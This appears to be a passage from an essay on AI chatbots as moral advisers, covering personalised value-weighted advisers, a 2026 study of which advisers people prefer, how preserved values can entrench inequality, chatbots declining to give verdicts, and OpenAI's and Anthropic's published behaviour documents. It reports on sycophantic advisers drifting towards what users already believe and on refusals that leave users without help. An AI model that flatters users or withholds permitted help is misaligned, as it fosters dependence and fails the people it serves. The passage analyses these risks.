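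Liu and colleagues also cite Sartre's example of a young man torn between going to war and staying with his mother. If he asks a priest for advice, he already has some idea what that priest will say, so in choosing the priest he has partly chosen the answer. Joan likewise partly chooses the answer when she chooses the weights. She remains responsible for the decision but may not feel that she is, because the verdict seems to come from somewhere else.

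Personalised advice could increase deference. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that people tend to think their own moral values are better than other people's, so they will readily trust an adviser that uses them. People may also feel that they have finished their moral work once they have set up the adviser. Giubilini and Savulescu expect less deference in some cases. If a utilitarian adviser told someone to give half his income to charity, he might decide that a third was enough, or that he wasn't a utilitarian after all. Liu and colleagues doubt that this would happen often, because people tend to accept advice that suits them and reject the rest. An adviser that learned from those reactions would gradually give users more of what they already believed. It would then resemble a chatbot that sides with its users, which *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*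 (2025) links to greater dependence.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested what people want from such advisers. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them replies to eight everyday dilemmas from three AI advisers built from their answers. In one dilemma, the user must choose between a close friend's party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who ranks caring for others above achievement, the three advisers would reply roughly as follows:

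| What the adviser matches | Its advice | How often people chose this adviser |
|---|---|---|
| The person's values and the decision they favour | Go, because being there shows you care | 31% |
| Only the decision | Go, because it helps your reputation | 29% |
| Only the values | Stay home, because friendship also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

People most often wanted to ask the adviser that argued from their values to the opposite conclusion. This is encouraging because it suggests that many people don't just want agreement. However, Park and colleagues inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire, not from what participants would actually do. Someone who cares a lot about her friends might still have planned to stay home, and the adviser would then have agreed with her. The study also didn't measure whether people deferred to the adviser they chose.

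When people imagined using the advisers for new tasks, they rejected all three in 12% of cases if the adviser would only be consulted, but in 38% if it would act for them. Those whose competing values were closest in strength were the most willing to consult an adviser. They rejected all three in 5% of cases, compared with 17% for those with the clearest priorities. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people who are torn between values, like Joan, may rely on such advisers most.

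Personalised advice should preserve many differences between people, but not all. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to set filters that everyone would share, ruling out, for instance, advice to kill or steal. Ready-made advisers might also change the views of the people who choose them. In Lyu and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbot that followed moral rules made people more inclined to follow rules. It also weakened their concern for overall consequences by about three quarters of a standard deviation compared with a control group. Someone who picked a rule-based adviser because she half agreed with it might end up agreeing with it much more.

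### When preserving differences preserves inequality

Suppose Joan's brother gets the same job offer and uses the same personalised adviser. Everyone has always told Joan that daughters look after their parents, so she sets the weight for family at 0.7. Nobody told him the same about sons, and he sets it at 0.4, so the adviser tells her to stay and him to go.

The adviser succeeded in respecting two people's different values without pushing either of them towards its own. But their values differ because of the way the family treats its daughters, and the advice confirms it. Joan may also be harder to persuade now, because an apparently impartial adviser has told her that her own values require her to stay. A chatbot that gave both of them the same default verdict might have done more to weaken the inequality, although it would have made them more alike.

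To address this, the adviser could ask Joan whether she would give the same weights if she were advising her brother. If she changed them, she would learn something about where they came from, and if she didn't, she would have a better reason to keep them. This combines personalised advice with Socratic questions and seems more promising than either design alone, but none of the studies described here tested it. Discounting Joan's values because she is a woman would be a mistake. Dular and Ward warn against assuming that oppressed people's values aren't really their own, and Joan may have thought carefully about hers.

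### Declining to give a verdict

A chatbot could also decline to tell Joan what she ought to do. This works best when she has time and other people to ask. She gets no verdict from the chatbot to defer to, and if she then talks to an aunt while the next person talks to a priest, the two will hear different views.

But she may have nobody better to ask, and the employer still wants an answer by Friday. If the chatbot is the better judge, its refusal leads to more wrong decisions, and her father might suffer from one of them. She could also go to the headmaster, or to another chatbot that answers everything. She would then defer just as much, and the values that spread would be those of whoever was most willing to give a verdict.

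Declining to answer also leaves existing values in place. In the earlier example of a village where 90% of people think a wife should do as her husband says, a woman who asks whether she has to obey may have nobody else to ask. A chatbot that declines doesn't impose its values on her, but it leaves her with neighbors who will nearly all give her the same answer. And if it declines only on questions it treats as controversial, somebody has to decide whether hers is controversial.

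A chatbot can withhold a verdict and keep talking, as the chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment did. That is more helpful to Joan than a flat refusal, but the chatbot can still influence what she gives weight to.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both documents combine several of these designs. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to "assume an objective point of view". Where people disagree, the models should describe the significant views fairly and in proportion to their support. They should still state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, are wrong. This is close to Overton pluralism with a limit on what counts as reasonable.

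In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to protect users' "epistemic autonomy", partly by encouraging them to think independently instead of relying on Claude. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues, and it may decline to give its view even when asked. Anthropic also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

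These are aims, so they don't show how the models behave. Sharma and colleagues' evidence that Claude often told users what to do comes from December 2025, before Anthropic published the constitution, so it can't show how well later models follow the constitution. Rahman and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that either company's models break these rules, because a chatbot can present both sides of a question and still change what a user cares about in the moment.

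It is also unclear which requests the rules about contested questions cover. They clearly apply when someone asks whether abortion is wrong. But Joan's message is about a job offer, a frail father and a deadline, so a model could easily treat it as a request for practical help. It might then give her a verdict on what children owe their parents, a question that divided the people surveyed in Germany almost as much as many political issues divide people.
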